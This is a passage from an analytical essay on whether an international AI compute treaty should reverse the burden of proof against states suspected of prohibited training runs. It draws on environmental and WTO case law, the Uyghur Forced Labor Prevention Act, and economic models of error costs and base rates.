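In *Separate Opinion of Judge Wolfrum* (2001), tribunal member Rüdiger Wolfrum accepted that precaution, where it applies, makes the state behind a project prove that the project is harmless. But he would not reverse the burden before a full hearing, because lawyers still disputed whether precaution was a binding rule for all states, and because any state with a plausible fear could then halt another's project automatically. A compute treaty would create the same problem if it made a state switch off its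 chips whenever a rival raised a plausible suspicion.

### Pulp Mills and the climate opinions

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach might help to interpret the 1975 river treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. It also found nothing in the treaty that placed the burden equally on both sides. The court expected Uruguay to provide relevant evidence in its possession. Such a duty makes the accuser's task easier, but the accuser still loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

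Argentina failed to prove that the mills had unlawfully polluted the river, but the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had breached its duty to cooperate with Argentina and their joint river commission while planning the mills. The failure to cooperate was easier to prove because letters and dates could show what Uruguay had not done, whereas the pollution claim depended on disputed science. A state accusing another under a compute treaty would have the same advantage if it relied on a missing declaration.

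Judge Cançado Trindade was dissatisfied with the court's treatment of precaution. In *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade*, he regretted that his colleagues had not dwelt on the general principles of environmental law, although both countries had invoked them.

Two later advisory opinions on climate change gave precaution more weight but did not shift the burden of proof. In May 2024 ITLOS advised that states must take all necessary measures against marine pollution from greenhouse gases, and that scientific uncertainty does not excuse them from acting. In July 2025 the ICJ advised that precaution helps to determine how much care a state must take. It kept its existing test for compensation, under which a claimant must show a sufficiently direct and certain link between a state's wrongful act and the damage. The ICJ considered that test flexible enough for climate cases, but still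 required the link to be established in each case.

Both opinions were advisory. No state was accused of a breach and no evidence about a state's conduct was in dispute, so neither court had to decide which side would lose if the evidence was inconclusive. The opinions may still help future claimants, because a stricter duty of care gives them more ways to prove a breach. For example, if a state failed to carry out a required assessment of a project's effects, the claimant could win without proving what those effects were.

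### Foster's case for reversal

In *Science and the Precautionary Principle in International Courts and Tribunals* (2011), the New Zealand legal scholar Caroline Foster defends reversing the burden of proof in some disputes. Under the ordinary rule, the complainant loses if experts cannot say whether a project will do harm, so a project can go ahead because nobody understands it well enough. This is hard to defend when the possible harm is serious or irreversible. A tribunal could require the complainant to make a prima facie case before reversing the burden, which would filter out baseless fears.

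In his separate opinion in *Pulp Mills*, Judge Christopher Greenwood suggested the more modest solution of leaving the burden on the complainant but requiring it to show only that environmental harm was more likely than not. He thought a higher standard would make such cases almost impossible for complainants to win.

However, neither solution helps much with an unlikely catastrophe. Suppose a tribunal thinks a project has a 10 per cent chance of destroying a fishery. The complainant loses under Greenwood's rule, because the harm is improbable. If the tribunal reverses the burden but keeps the same standard, the project's owner still wins, because it can show that the fishery will probably survive. The owner loses only if it has to prove something harder, such as the absence of any significant risk. The Oslo procedure was strict mainly because it required countries to show that their waste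 caused no harm, rather than just that harm was unlikely.

A standard this high is open to an objection that the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Stopping an activity has risks too, so a rule that forbids every risk would forbid the precaution as well. If the weather agency could not train its model until it had ruled out every possible misuse, people might die in storms that the model would have predicted. A treaty that reversed the burden would therefore need to specify how much risk is acceptable, which the World Charter did not.

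### Permission beforehand and guilt afterwards

After *Pulp Mills*, drafters of a compute treaty could not expect a preamble's reference to precaution to shift the burden of proof. They would have to write the reversal into the treaty's operative provisions and specify what the accused state must prove.

The environmental texts are a limited model for AI treaties because they mostly govern whether an activity may go ahead. If Britain had failed to justify dumping the paracetamol residue, the manufacturer would have needed another way to dispose of it, but nobody would have found that Britain had broken the treaty. The driftnet moratorium was harsher because it ended a livelihood, but it too regulated future fishing without treating the crews' past catches as violations.

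Even the people who used driftnets did not know for certain what the nets would do to a fish population over several decades. In a dispute about a past training run, however, the accused state usually knows what happened. Precaution is therefore a weaker reason to presume a breach than New Zealand's other argument, that France controlled the evidence.

Precaution fits better before training starts, when even the developer may not know what a large model will be able to do. But regulators deciding whether to permit training would have no model to test, whereas under the Oslo Commission a chemist could analyse a waste before anyone dumped it.

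No permit procedure would catch a ship that dumped its waste secretly at night, or a developer that hid its training run.

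## Reversed burdens in trade law

The closest existing match for a compute presumption is Article 10.3 of the WTO's Agreement on Agriculture. If a state exports more of a farm product than the commitment level it has accepted, it must prove that it did not subsidise the excess. A state that fails to prove this is in breach of the treaty, whereas a country that could not justify dumping waste under the Oslo procedure was not in breach.

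### Article 10.3 and Canadian milk

When the agreement took effect in 1995, states that subsidised farm exports accepted limits for particular products, on both the money they spent and the quantity they subsidised. Canada's quantity limit for cheese was 9,076 tonnes. It could legally export more, as long as it did not subsidise the excess. A complaint therefore had to cover both quantity and subsidy, and Article 10.3 divides the burden of proof between the two sides. If Canada exported 12,000 tonnes, a complainant would have to prove the tonnage, and Canada would then have to prove that it had not subsidised the 2,924 tonnes above the limit.

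The Appellate Body first interpreted the clause in the WTO's *Canada – Dairy* ruling (2002), near the end of a long dispute with New Zealand and the United States. The two countries had complained about a scheme that supplied Canadian exporters with cheap milk, and they won in 1999, according to the case summaries in the WTO's *Canada – Dairy* (2021). Canada then let farmers sell "commercial export milk" to processors at any price they agreed on. Farmers needed no permit, and the government did not handle the money. The complainants thought this was still a subsidy. Their first challenge to the new system ended in December 2001 with that question undecided, because the Appellate Body rejected the panel's test for a subsidy but lacked the facts to apply its own. They immediately brought a second challenge.

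The parties agreed that Article 10.3 put the burden on Canada, but they disagreed about what this meant. The panel required New Zealand and the United States to make a prima facie case that a subsidy existed before Canada had to answer. Canada argued that it only had to produce enough evidence to raise a presumption in its own favour, which the complainants would then have to rebut. Canada's position resembles Thayer's rule, under which the accused can return the burden to the accuser by producing evidence.

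The Appellate Body rejected both views. Once the complainants had proved the excess quantity, Canada had to prove that it had granted no subsidy, and any remaining doubt counted against it. A complainant could therefore win without offering any evidence of a subsidy. This is Morgan's rule in a treaty between states, and the Appellate Body derived it from the words "must establish". The panel's mistake did not change the result, because the panel had found a prima facie case and then correctly placed the burden on Canada.

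### How Canada failed

Canada had to show either that the export milk involved no "payments" to processors or that government action had not financed them. The Appellate Body treated the sale of milk below its cost of production as a payment in kind, because the farmer gives the buyer something of value. In 2000 milk cost an average of C$57.27 per hectolitre (100 litres) to produce, and export milk sold for about C$29. In 2001 the cost was C$58.12 and the price C$31.72.

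Canada objected to how the complainants had calculated these costs. It wanted to compare the price with each farmer's own costs and to leave out unpaid family labour and the owner's capital. The Appellate Body held that the treaty bound Canada as a whole, so a national average was the right measure, and that family labour had a cost because the family could have earned money elsewhere. Canada had also argued for individual figures but supplied averages for ten groups of farmers, and it offered no alternative way to value family labour.

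Canada complained that the panel had given it a burden it "cannot possibly be expected to meet". The Appellate Body did not have to decide whether Canada was right, because the complaint depended on the method of counting costs that the Appellate Body had just rejected.

The question of financing was less clear. Canada's government set a high price for milk sold at home, which let most farmers recover the full cost of their land, cows and machinery from those sales. They could then profit from exporting extra milk at any price above the small additional cost of producing it. The panel found only that a significant percentage of farmers were "likely" to be doing this. The WTO Appellate Body considered the likelihood rather high, and added that Canada had the burden of proof in any event.

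The reversal helped the complainants most on this point, because they did not have to show how particular farmers had paid for their exports. But they might well have won under the ordinary rule, since export milk sold for little more than half of what it cost to produce, and the cost figures came from Canada's own dairy commission. The case shows how a reversed burden works between states, but it is weak evidence of how often reversing the burden changes the result. The three governments settled the dispute in May 2003.

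### From cheese to compute

If a compute treaty copied Article 10.3, the neighbour would win the weather agency's case on evenly balanced evidence, as it did under Morgan's rule.

Canada was in a better position than the agency's state might be, because it only had to answer for the particular milk schemes in the complaint. The text of Article 10.3 is broader and requires proof that "no export subsidy" of any kind exists, which sounds impossible to prove.

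Exports are also easier to verify than computation, because the importing country's customs service records the same shipments, whereas nobody outside a data centre receives a matching record of what its chips did. Although Canada had the burden of proof, its opponents could read most of the relevant evidence, so the tribunal seldom had to decide against Canada merely for failing to provide evidence. If a state trained a secret military model, its opponents would lack access to much more of the evidence.

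The Appellate Body thought Article 10.3 gave states an incentive to be able to demonstrate compliance. A compute presumption would similarly encourage states to keep training logs, register their chips and hand over hashes in advance, but only if the rule specified beforehand which records would be enough.

The consequences for Canada were also mild, and no government treated the milk as a security threat. The Appellate Body recommended that Canada bring its dairy schemes into line with the agreement. New Zealand and the United States had asked for permission to retaliate with trade measures but had put that request on hold during the proceedings.

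The panel in a later dispute, *European Communities – Export Subsidies on Sugar*, also required the exporter to prove that it had not subsidised the excess. In 2015 WTO members agreed to abolish farm export subsidies. Article 10.3 is still in the agreement, but most members have given up the practice it covers.

### The limits of the presumption in US – Upland Cotton

In *US – Upland Cotton* (2005), the WTO Appellate Body refused to extend Article 10.3 to products for which a state had accepted no limit. Brazil had challenged American guarantees that protected exporters if foreign buyers failed to pay. The United States had no export subsidy limit for cotton, and the panel had treated this as a limit of zero. On that reading, any cotton export would exceed the limit and require the United States to prove that it had granted no subsidy.

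The Appellate Body called this "an extreme result", because it would presume that every export of such a product was subsidised. It thought the presumption made sense for a product with a limit, since a state that lists a product reserves the right to subsidise it. If the state then exports more than the listed quantity, it is reasonable to ask whether it also subsidised the excess. There is no similar reason to ask this about an ordinary cotton shipment. The Appellate Body also noted that complainants had to prove the subsidy in disputes about industrial goods, where export subsidies were equally forbidden.

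A strict prohibition therefore did not justify a strict presumption. By the Appellate Body's reasoning, a compute treaty that allows no general-purpose models should still have a trigger that separates suspicious activity from ordinary activity. Its drafters might argue that a total ban needs the strongest possible presumption, triggered by any large use of chips, but a threshold that routine scientific computing often crossed would separate the two badly. A presumption would be easier to defend if each state had a quota of general-purpose models and the question was whether it had exceeded the quota.

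Brazil won anyway, because the panel had found enough evidence under the ordinary rule. The guarantees counted as subsidies if the fees did not cover the programmes' long-term costs. Brazil used US budget data to calculate a shortfall of slightly more than $1 billion for 1993 to 2002, while the United States calculated a surplus of about $630 million. Most of the difference came from about $1.6 billion in rescheduled debt, which the United States wanted to treat more favourably than the panel accepted.

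Compute figures have the same weakness, since an estimate can double when the accuser assumes a different number format. The panel could settle the argument about debt because it had both sides' calculations. A tribunal that received only a total from each side would have had to decide the issue on the burden of proof.

### The 5 per cent presumption

Under the WTO's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures*, most subsidies on industrial goods are legal unless they harm another member's interests. One form of harm is "serious prejudice", such as lost sales or significantly lower prices. Article 6.1, which applied only briefly, deemed serious prejudice to exist if a subsidy exceeded 5 per cent of the product's value. The same presumption covered most subsidies for operating losses and the forgiveness of government debt.

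Article 6.2 made this rule rebuttable, although the word "deemed" usually suggests a fixed one. A subsidising state could escape the finding by showing that its subsidy had none of the effects listed in Article 6.3. Those effects were displacing another member's goods in the state's own market or in third countries, significantly undercutting or depressing prices, causing competitors to lose sales, and raising the state's share of the world market for a commodity in a consistent trend.

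If a firm sold $100 million of steel a year and its government gave it $6 million, a complainant would need only evidence of the 6 per cent rate to begin a case. The government would then have to show that the money had not taken sales from foreign steelmakers or pushed down prices. Showing this is harder than proving one harmful effect, because a single lost market could defeat the defence.

The better justification for this reversal was that large subsidies usually distort trade. Access to evidence was a poor reason, because the complainant still had to prove how much the subsidising government had paid, which that government already knew. Evidence of the harm was mostly in foreign markets, and the complainant's own companies knew best which sales they had lost. The agreement reduced the subsidising government's disadvantage by requiring members in whose markets the harm had allegedly occurred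 to share information about prices and market shares.

The negotiators made several exceptions. They did not apply the 5 per cent threshold to civil aircraft, for which they expected separate rules. Article 27.8 exempted developing countries from the presumption, so a complainant had to prove the harm with positive evidence. A compute treaty could similarly exempt states with few chips, though a large developer might then move its training to one of them.

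According to the US International Trade Administration's *WTO Statement of Administrative Action (Subsidies and Countervailing Measures)*, the presumption was part of a five-year trial together with Articles 8 and 9, which protected certain subsidies for research, poor regions and environmental improvements. All of these provisions would end automatically unless every member of the subsidies committee agreed to extend them.

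They did not agree, and the presumption lapsed at the end of 1999. The argument seems to have been mainly about the protected subsidies. Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows trade talks, reported that Canada, the European Community, South Korea and others wanted to extend Articles 8 and 9. India, Brazil, Thailand, the Philippines and New Zealand opposed this, with India objecting that only developed countries had benefited. The United States would have accepted an extension if everyone else had. The US Trade Representative's page on industrial subsidies confirms that the protected category expired.

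The end of Article 6.1 is therefore not good evidence that the presumption had worked badly. It does show that when a presumption needs unanimous renewal, any state that expects it to be used against that state can end it by not agreeing to renew it. Drafters of a compute treaty who want periodic reviews could avoid this by keeping the presumption in force unless members vote to remove it.

### The 2020 proposal to bring it back

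Japan, the United States and the European Union tried to revive the idea 20 years later. Their *Joint Statement of the Trilateral Meeting of the Trade Ministers* (USTR, 2020) proposed that certain subsidies should "justify a reversal of the burden of proof". Examples included excessively large subsidies, support that kept uncompetitive firms in business, and subsidies that created massive manufacturing capacity without private investment. The ministers named no country, though many readers assumed they meant China.

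A subsidising state would have had to show that its subsidy had no serious negative effects on trade or capacity and that it had been open about the subsidy. If it could not show that there was no serious harm, it would have had to withdraw the subsidy immediately. The ministers did not define "excessively large", so the proposed trigger was vaguer than the 5 per cent threshold it would have replaced. They promised further work on the trigger's scope.

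The ministers also separately proposed a rule for unreported subsidies, which is closer to a presumption about undeclared chips. WTO members are supposed to notify the organisation of their subsidies, but the ministers called the state of notifications "dismal". Under their proposal, another member could report a subsidy that a state had left out, and the subsidy would then become prohibited unless the state supplied the required information in writing by a deadline.

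The state would only have had to disclose the subsidy, not prove that it was harmless. A compute treaty could treat an undeclared data centre the same way. If another state reported the site, using it would become illegal unless the host registered the chips and let inspectors in by a set date. An innocent host could do this much more easily than it could prove what the chips had done for the past year. But a state that had already trained a prohibited model could also comply and keep the model, so the rule would need another way to deal with past training.

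WTO members have not adopted either proposal. New subsidy rules need broad agreement, in practice usually consensus. A state that expected to have to justify its industrial policy would have little reason to consent. The same problem would arise if some states tried to add a compute presumption to an AI treaty after it entered into force.

### Process patents and secret methods

Under Article 34 of the WTO's TRIPS agreement on intellectual property, a court may reverse the burden of proof in lawsuits between private parties over patents on manufacturing processes, because the accused party is the one who knows what happened.

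Suppose a company patents a new process for making a painkiller, and a rival starts selling tablets containing the same chemical. The patent owner can analyse the tablets, but the analysis may not reveal how the rival made them. Without a reversed burden, the rival could win by keeping its process secret. Article 34 of the TRIPS Agreement requires that courts be able to order the rival to prove that its process is different.

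Every WTO member must also require its courts, in at least one of two situations, to presume that a rival's identical product was made by the patented process unless the rival proves otherwise. The first situation is that the product is new, so the patented process may be the only known way to make it. The second is that the patent owner shows that reasonable efforts have failed to establish which process the rival used, and that there is a substantial likelihood it was the patented one.

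The condition about likelihood and reasonable efforts would suit a compute treaty. Before the accused state had to answer, the accuser would have to show that a prohibited run was substantially likely and that it had tried to find out what the chips were doing, for example by asking for the state's records and offering an inspection that protected secrets. A compute figure alone would rarely meet this condition, because 3 × 10^24 FLOP could have produced many kinds of model, whereas an identical chemical is direct evidence of a process that makes it.

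Article 34 requires the court to take account of the defendant's legitimate interest in protecting manufacturing and business secrets when the defendant presents its evidence, but does not specify how. A court might let an independent expert examine the process and report only whether it infringes the patent, or restrict the documents to the other side's lawyers. Both parties are usually subject to the same court, which can punish anyone who leaks the documents. A treaty tribunal would have much less control over a rival government that learned how a military AI model worked, so it would depend more on technical protections such as sealed computers.

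### The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has applied a reversed burden to thousands of shipments a year under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022. The law creates a rebuttable presumption that goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang are products of forced labour, which bars them from the United States, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Updates Forced Labor Enforcement Statistics* explains. It applies the same presumption to goods from companies on a government list.

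An importer can rebut the presumption only with "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between "more likely than not" and proof beyond reasonable doubt. A separate US law applies the same presumption and standard to goods made by North Korean workers anywhere in the world.

Customs officers also have an older power to stop goods without either presumption. They must reasonably suspect that a product involved forced labour before they issue an order against it. *New Compliance Tools* (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, 2026) reports five such orders in 2025 and four in the first half of 2026. An order can cover many shipments, so these figures are not directly comparable with the thousands stopped under the Uyghur Act, but the presumption spares officers from having to investigate each product first.

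### Outside the law, or inside it and innocent

An importer whose goods CBP detains can request an applicability review or an exception. In an applicability review, the importer argues that the goods have no connection to Xinjiang or a listed company. For example, a firm importing solar panels from Vietnam might use invoices and shipping records to show that the silicon came from Germany. In an exception request, the importer accepts that the law applies and tries to prove that the goods were made without forced labor. CBP treats these as separate filings, and its notice *Launch of the Forced Labor Portal* requires importers to submit them through an online system from January 2026.

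The importer of the solar panels disputes the basic fact that triggers the presumption, so it does not have to prove anything about working conditions in Xinjiang. A compute treaty would likewise separate disputing the compute figure from proving that the model was harmless. It should let a state argue both, since a state that is wrong about its compute figure may still have a harmless model.

McAllister and colleagues write that under CBP's June 2026 guidance, officers may detain or exclude goods when they suspect a connection to Xinjiang but have not confirmed it. The importer then has 30 days to respond. If officers determine that the connection exists, they exclude the goods, and the importer has 180 days to protest.

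A presumption normally arises only after the accuser has proved the basic fact. When goods are detained on suspicion, however, the importer may have to disprove that fact while they sit in a warehouse. A treaty body that switched off chips because a run might have crossed the threshold would put a state in the same position, and so would extend the reversed burden beyond what the text of the presumption suggested.

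McAllister and colleagues warn importers that sworn statements, redacted records and untranslated documents are unlikely to satisfy CBP, and that a gap in the evidence for one supplier can undermine an entire exception request. They recommend collecting purchase orders, production records and transport documents before the goods arrive. CBP may also use isotopic testing, which compares forms of the same chemical elements to check where a material came from. The results don't depend on the supplier's word, but they cannot show whether a worker was free to leave.

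### Shipments stopped, released and denied

CBP publishes a dashboard of shipments it has stopped, released, denied entry or not yet decided on. The table uses dashboard figures reported in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Forced Labor Enforcement Efforts Increasing*, the same firm's later update, Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), and McAllister and colleagues. US fiscal years begin in October.

| Period | Stopped | Released | Denied | Reported by |
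|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 to May 2023 | 4,269 | 1,608 (37.7 per cent) | 679 (15.9 per cent) | Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg |
| October to December 2023 | 1,146 | 234 (20 per cent) | 196 (17 per cent) | Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg |
| Fiscal year 2025 | About 7,325 | About 6.5 per cent | Not given | Troutman Pepper Locke |
| Fiscal year 2025 to April 2026 | 17,651 | Not given | 10,959 (62 per cent) | McAllister and colleagues |

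The latest totals are hard to reconcile. Miller (2026), in *CBP Updates UFLPA Statistics Dashboard*, reports that just over 18,000 shipments have been reviewed since 2022, worth $3.81 billion in total, or more than $200,000 each on average. McAllister and colleagues count 17,651 shipments worth only $294.76 million, or about $17,000 each. If CBP stopped 7,325 shipments in fiscal 2025, their total implies more than 10,000 in the next seven months, yet they describe enforcement in 2026 as generally in line with 2025. The two sets of figures may count different things, so the 62 per cent should be treated cautiously.

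The fall in the share released is also less clear than it looks, because CBP had not yet decided on 62 per cent of the shipments it stopped in late 2023 and may have admitted some of them later. Still, CBP admitted only about 480 of the 7,325 shipments, or 6.5 per cent, which is low for a whole year.

These figures do not show how many of the goods involved forced labour. CBP can deny entry because an importer's records are incomplete, even if no forced labour was used. The importer of a small consignment may give up if tracing its suppliers would cost more than the goods are worth. The number of shipments released is a better minimum estimate of mistaken stops. CBP concluded that at least 1,608 of the first 4,269 shipments it stopped could enter the country, so more than a third of those stops delayed admissible goods.

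The figures also don't show how often anyone rebuts the presumption. Troutman Pepper Locke notes that the dashboard combines goods that fell outside the law with goods that qualified for an exception. Most releases probably belong to the first group, because an invoice from a German supplier is much easier to obtain than clear and convincing evidence about a factory in Xinjiang. If so, the presumption is close to a ban on goods that do come from the region, even though the law allows importers to rebut it.

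### Criticism and defence of the Act

China denies that it uses forced labour in Xinjiang and condemns the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act as interference and protectionism. Importers object that the materials in their products pass through many tiers of suppliers, and that they may have no contract with the company that mined the ore or grew the cotton. An American retailer may know almost as little about a distant supplier as the customs officer does, which weakens the usual argument for reversing the burden of proof, that the accused knows the facts.

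The law's supporters reply that the importer at least chose its suppliers and can demand records before paying. They argue that ordinary proof is impossible in Xinjiang because workers under heavy surveillance cannot speak freely to an inspector. Several large auditing firms stopped inspecting labour conditions there in 2020 for similar reasons. If customs officers had to prove forced labour for each shipment, the government that prevented the inspections would benefit from the missing evidence.

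This is a strong defence of the presumption, but it also explains why rebuttal is so hard. Auditors who cannot reliably establish whether workers were forced cannot help an importer prove that they were free. Congress accepted that the law would block some goods made without forced labour, and importers can often avoid the problem by buying elsewhere. A state accused over its own data centre could not avoid the accusation by switching suppliers. But it would usually know what its chips had done, so it could rebut the presumption more easily than an American retailer can, provided it was willing to reveal the evidence.

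### The trade rules compared

The table describes what follows when the accused party fails to rebut the presumption.

| Rule | Trigger | Presumed fact | Who holds the evidence | Outcome | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture Agreement, Article 10.3 | Exports above an accepted quantity | The state subsidised the excess | Mainly the exporting state, though much of it may be public | Breach; the state must change its scheme | In force, but members have agreed to abolish the subsidies |
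| Subsidies Agreement, Articles 6.1 and 6.2 | A subsidy above 5 per cent, or one of three other types | Serious harm to another member | The subsidising state has the payments; foreign markets show the effects | The state must remove the harm or withdraw the subsidy | Lapsed at the end of 1999 |
| 2020 proposal, harmful subsidies | An excessively large subsidy or another listed type | Serious harm to trade or capacity | As under Article 6.1 | Immediate withdrawal | Not adopted |
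| 2020 proposal, unreported subsidies | Another member reports a subsidy the state left out | None; the state must disclose the details | The subsidising state | The subsidy becomes prohibited | Not adopted |
| TRIPS, Article 34 | An identical product, plus novelty or a substantial likelihood of copying | The defendant used the patented process | The defendant | The court treats the product as infringing | In force |
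| Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act | A connection to Xinjiang or a listed company | Forced labour | Distant suppliers, often beyond the importer's reach | The goods cannot enter the United States | In force |

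## When evidence and costs justify shifting the burden

The argument for a compute presumption has four premises. The accused state holds the evidence, the trigger is strong enough evidence of a breach to act on, a missed breach does more harm than a false finding, and an innocent state can clear itself without undue hardship. The second and third must be judged together, because a weak trigger may justify sending inspectors to a data centre but not bombing it.

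### Whose evidence costs less

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, treat the burden of proof as a way to save money. By "burden of proof" they mean only the duty to produce evidence. In their model both sides know what the evidence shows. The side with the burden presents the evidence if it is favourable, and the other side never needs to present anything. The accuser should therefore have the burden when

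probability of breach × accuser's cost of proving it < probability of compliance × accused's cost of proving compliance

Suppose that producing evidence costs a plaintiff 50 per cent more than it costs the defendant, and that 90 per cent of people obey the law. The plaintiff should then have the burden unless the known facts are at least six times as likely after a violation as after lawful conduct. A surgical instrument left inside a patient would pass this test, because careful surgeons almost never leave one behind, but a failed operation might not. Costs alone can also determine who has the burden. In the US tax court, the taxpayer usually has it, even though the government is making the claim, because the taxpayer has the financial records. An accused state similarly has its own training logs.

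*A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (Sanchirico, 2008) counts against the first premise. It studies how the prospect of a lawsuit affects behaviour beforehand, and finds that when the dispute is about one party's conduct, placing the burden on the other party gives the strongest incentive to behave well. On that view, the accuser should have to prove what the weather agency did. But this matters less if the accuser can't obtain the evidence, because a state that expects its rival to have only power readings has little reason to fear a hearing.

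The agency's better access to evidence is a good reason to make it produce its logs, which is all that Thayer's rule requires. Under Morgan's rule, the agency would also lose if it had handed over everything and the tribunal remained undecided. That rule needs support from the other premises, because by then the agency no longer has better access than its accuser to whatever evidence is missing.

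### How many alarms are real

In a hypothetical treaty with invented figures, inspectors monitor 10,000 clusters, 10 of which are in breach. The monitoring system raises an alarm at 95 per cent of the clusters in breach and at 1 per cent of the lawful ones. On average, it catches 9.5 of the 10 breaches and wrongly flags 99.9 of the 9,990 lawful clusters. Only 9.5 of the 109.4 alarms, or about 9 per cent, correspond to actual breaches.

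A system that catches 95 per cent of breaches can be right in fewer than 95 per cent of the alarms it raises. If lawful clusters outnumber the others by 999 to one, even a small error rate on lawful clusters produces many false alarms. The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common breaches are, which nobody would know when the treaty began.

| Clusters in breach, out of 10,000 | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
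|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 100 | 0.9 per cent |
| 10 | 9.5 | 100 | 9 per cent |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 49 per cent |

This is a serious objection to the second premise. If a treaty presumed a breach after every alarm, about ten presumptions would be wrong for each one that was right. The presumption would also become less accurate as compliance improved, because a smaller share of alarms would come from real breaches.

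A second check would help. If inspectors retested every flagged cluster with a different method that had the same error rates, about 90 per cent of the clusters that failed both tests would be in breach. This assumes that the two methods make unrelated mistakes. If the same innocent activity, such as a secret military simulation, could set off both, failing the second test would add little evidence of a breach.

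The low share of alarms that are real also affects who should produce the evidence. After one alarm, the odds are about 10.5 to 1 that the cluster is lawful. Under Hay and Spier's formula, shifting the duty to produce evidence to the state saves money only if producing it would cost the accuser more than 10.5 times what it would cost the state. A gap that large is plausible when the state only has to open a file, but much less plausible when the file contains military secrets.

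### The cost of each mistake

Whether a 9 per cent chance of a breach is enough to act on depends on the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability of a breach, C_false the cost of a false finding and C_missed the cost of a missed breach. If the treaty body acts, its expected cost from error is (1 − p) × C_false. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_missed. It should therefore act when

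p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent, the usual standard in American civil cases. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, criticises courts and scholars for assuming this equality with little argument. He points out that doctors don't choose treatments this way. They may recommend vitamins to patients who will probably not benefit, but they want to be almost certain that a dangerous operation is warranted before performing it. Similarly, an examiner should be surer of a driver's competence if the driver will carry hazardous cargo than if the driver is an ordinary motorist.

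Suppose that an alarm in the invented treaty leads to an inspection, and that a missed breach is 100 times as bad as a needless inspection. An inspection is then justified if the probability of a breach is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent, and the alarm meets that bar. If the response is so severe that a missed breach is only five times as bad as a mistaken response, the bar rises to one in six, or about 17 per cent, and the treaty body should not act on the alarm alone. With these alarms, it should do so only if a missed breach is more than about 10.5 times as bad as a mistaken response.

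Whether an alarm justifies even an inspection depends on the base rate. If only one of the 10,000 clusters were in breach, 0.94 per cent of alarms would be real, just below the 0.99 per cent threshold for inspecting.

The third premise has a problem when the feared harm is human extinction. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent, and they argue that nobody can be allowed to build a superintelligence even once. If C_missed is practically infinite, the threshold falls to practically zero, and any suspicion would justify any response.

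But the harm to weigh is that of missing a single breach, and most breaches of a compute limit would not produce a superintelligence. Suppose that a catastrophe would be 100,000 times as bad as a needless inspection. If one missed breach in 1,000 led to catastrophe, a miss would on average be as bad as 100 needless inspections, and the bar would be about 1 per cent. If only one in 10,000 did, the bar would be about 9.1 per cent, slightly above the 8.7 per cent of alarms that are real. The decision therefore depends on how often a missed breach would lead to catastrophe, which nobody can estimate well.

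C_missed should also include only the harm that the response would prevent. If the developer has already copied the model abroad, shutting down the original cluster prevents much less harm. A false finding can also be catastrophic, since an attack on the wrong data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. Kaplow notes that multiplying the stakes on both sides by the same amount doesn't change the balance between them. The third premise is therefore strong for inspections and temporary pauses, but much weaker for force.

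### Stopping a run and punishing one

The cost formula works best for decisions about whether to allow future activity, such as whether a cluster may keep running. Kaplow uses similar reasoning for drug approvals, licences and mergers, where the authority treats the pool of applicants as fixed and weighs the harm and benefit of letting them proceed. He argues that penalties for past conduct need a different analysis, because people change their behaviour when they learn how much evidence the tribunal requires.

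Requiring less evidence for a penalty deters some prohibited training runs, but it also discourages lawful ones that inspectors might mistake for them. A weather agency, for example, might train a smaller model and accept worse forecasts to avoid an accusation. The best standard of evidence depends on how many runs of each kind a change would stop and what the world would gain or lose from stopping them. The probability that the state before the tribunal is guilty doesn't settle either question. The tribunal should demand very strong evidence if penalties would barely deter determined violators but would discourage many scientists, and less if a slightly lower standard would stop many dangerous runs and few harmless ones.

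Kaplow also shows that a stricter standard of proof could increase the number of innocent parties found liable. When lawful activity carries less legal risk, more people engage in it, so more of them may come before a tribunal by mistake. This won't always happen, but drafters cannot assume that a stricter standard protects more innocent states.

Treaty parties could therefore use the cost formula to decide when to inspect a cluster or pause its work. They would need separate reasons, and usually better evidence, before declaring a state in breach.

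### Silence and secrets

Hay and Spier's model explains why a tribunal might hold silence against a state. If both sides know that a perfectly reliable record exists, an innocent state that would lose without the record will produce it. The tribunal can therefore infer from the state's silence that the record is damaging.

The inference works only if presenting the record would hurt a party much less than losing, as Hay and Spier assume. Harack and colleagues explain why this assumption often fails between rival states. The harm from disclosure depends on how sensitive the information is, how much irrelevant information comes with it, and how much the rival's intelligence agencies already know. A state might even be bluffing about its strength. If half its chips were idle because it lacked the engineers to use them, it could prove its innocence only by revealing this weakness, and might prefer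 to let its rivals think it was cheating.

This is the main objection to the fourth premise, and a government could exploit the problem. Hay and Spier note that a defendant with the burden will pay something to avoid the expense of proving its case, so a plaintiff may sue without a good claim in the hope of a settlement. Under a compute treaty, a government could accuse a rival of breach mainly to extract a trade concession or a look at the rival's data centres.

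Drafters could discourage such accusations by making the accuser pay for failed ones. Secrecy is harder to deal with until sealed checks become reliable. Until then, the fourth premise holds for states that can safely show their records to rivals but often fails for others.

### The penalty for declaring

A presumption triggered by declared compute burdens the states that declare. Let K be an innocent state's expected loss from having to answer the presumption, including the risk of failing to rebut it. If the state declares its run, its expected loss is K. Hiding the run reduces that to 0.2 × K if inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of finding it, provided that the same presumption applies on discovery and hiding brings no other penalty. For the state to prefer declaring, its total loss on discovery of an undeclared run would have to exceed 5 × K, or 20 × K if the chance of discovery were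 5 per cent.

The draft by Scher and colleagues has a version of this problem. Article IV requires a state that discovers a training run above the limits to report it and stop it. A government that caught a company breaking the rules would then have to supply evidence that could justify an attack on a data centre in its own territory.

One answer is to attach the heavier presumption to undeclared use. In *Johnson v. Austin* (1979), which Hay and Spier cite, a Michigan court presumed that hit-and-run drivers had been negligent, reasoning that only a driver who feared liability would risk prison by leaving the scene. A state that hides 10,000 chips likewise takes a risk it could have avoided by declaring them, which suggests that it feared what a declaration would reveal.

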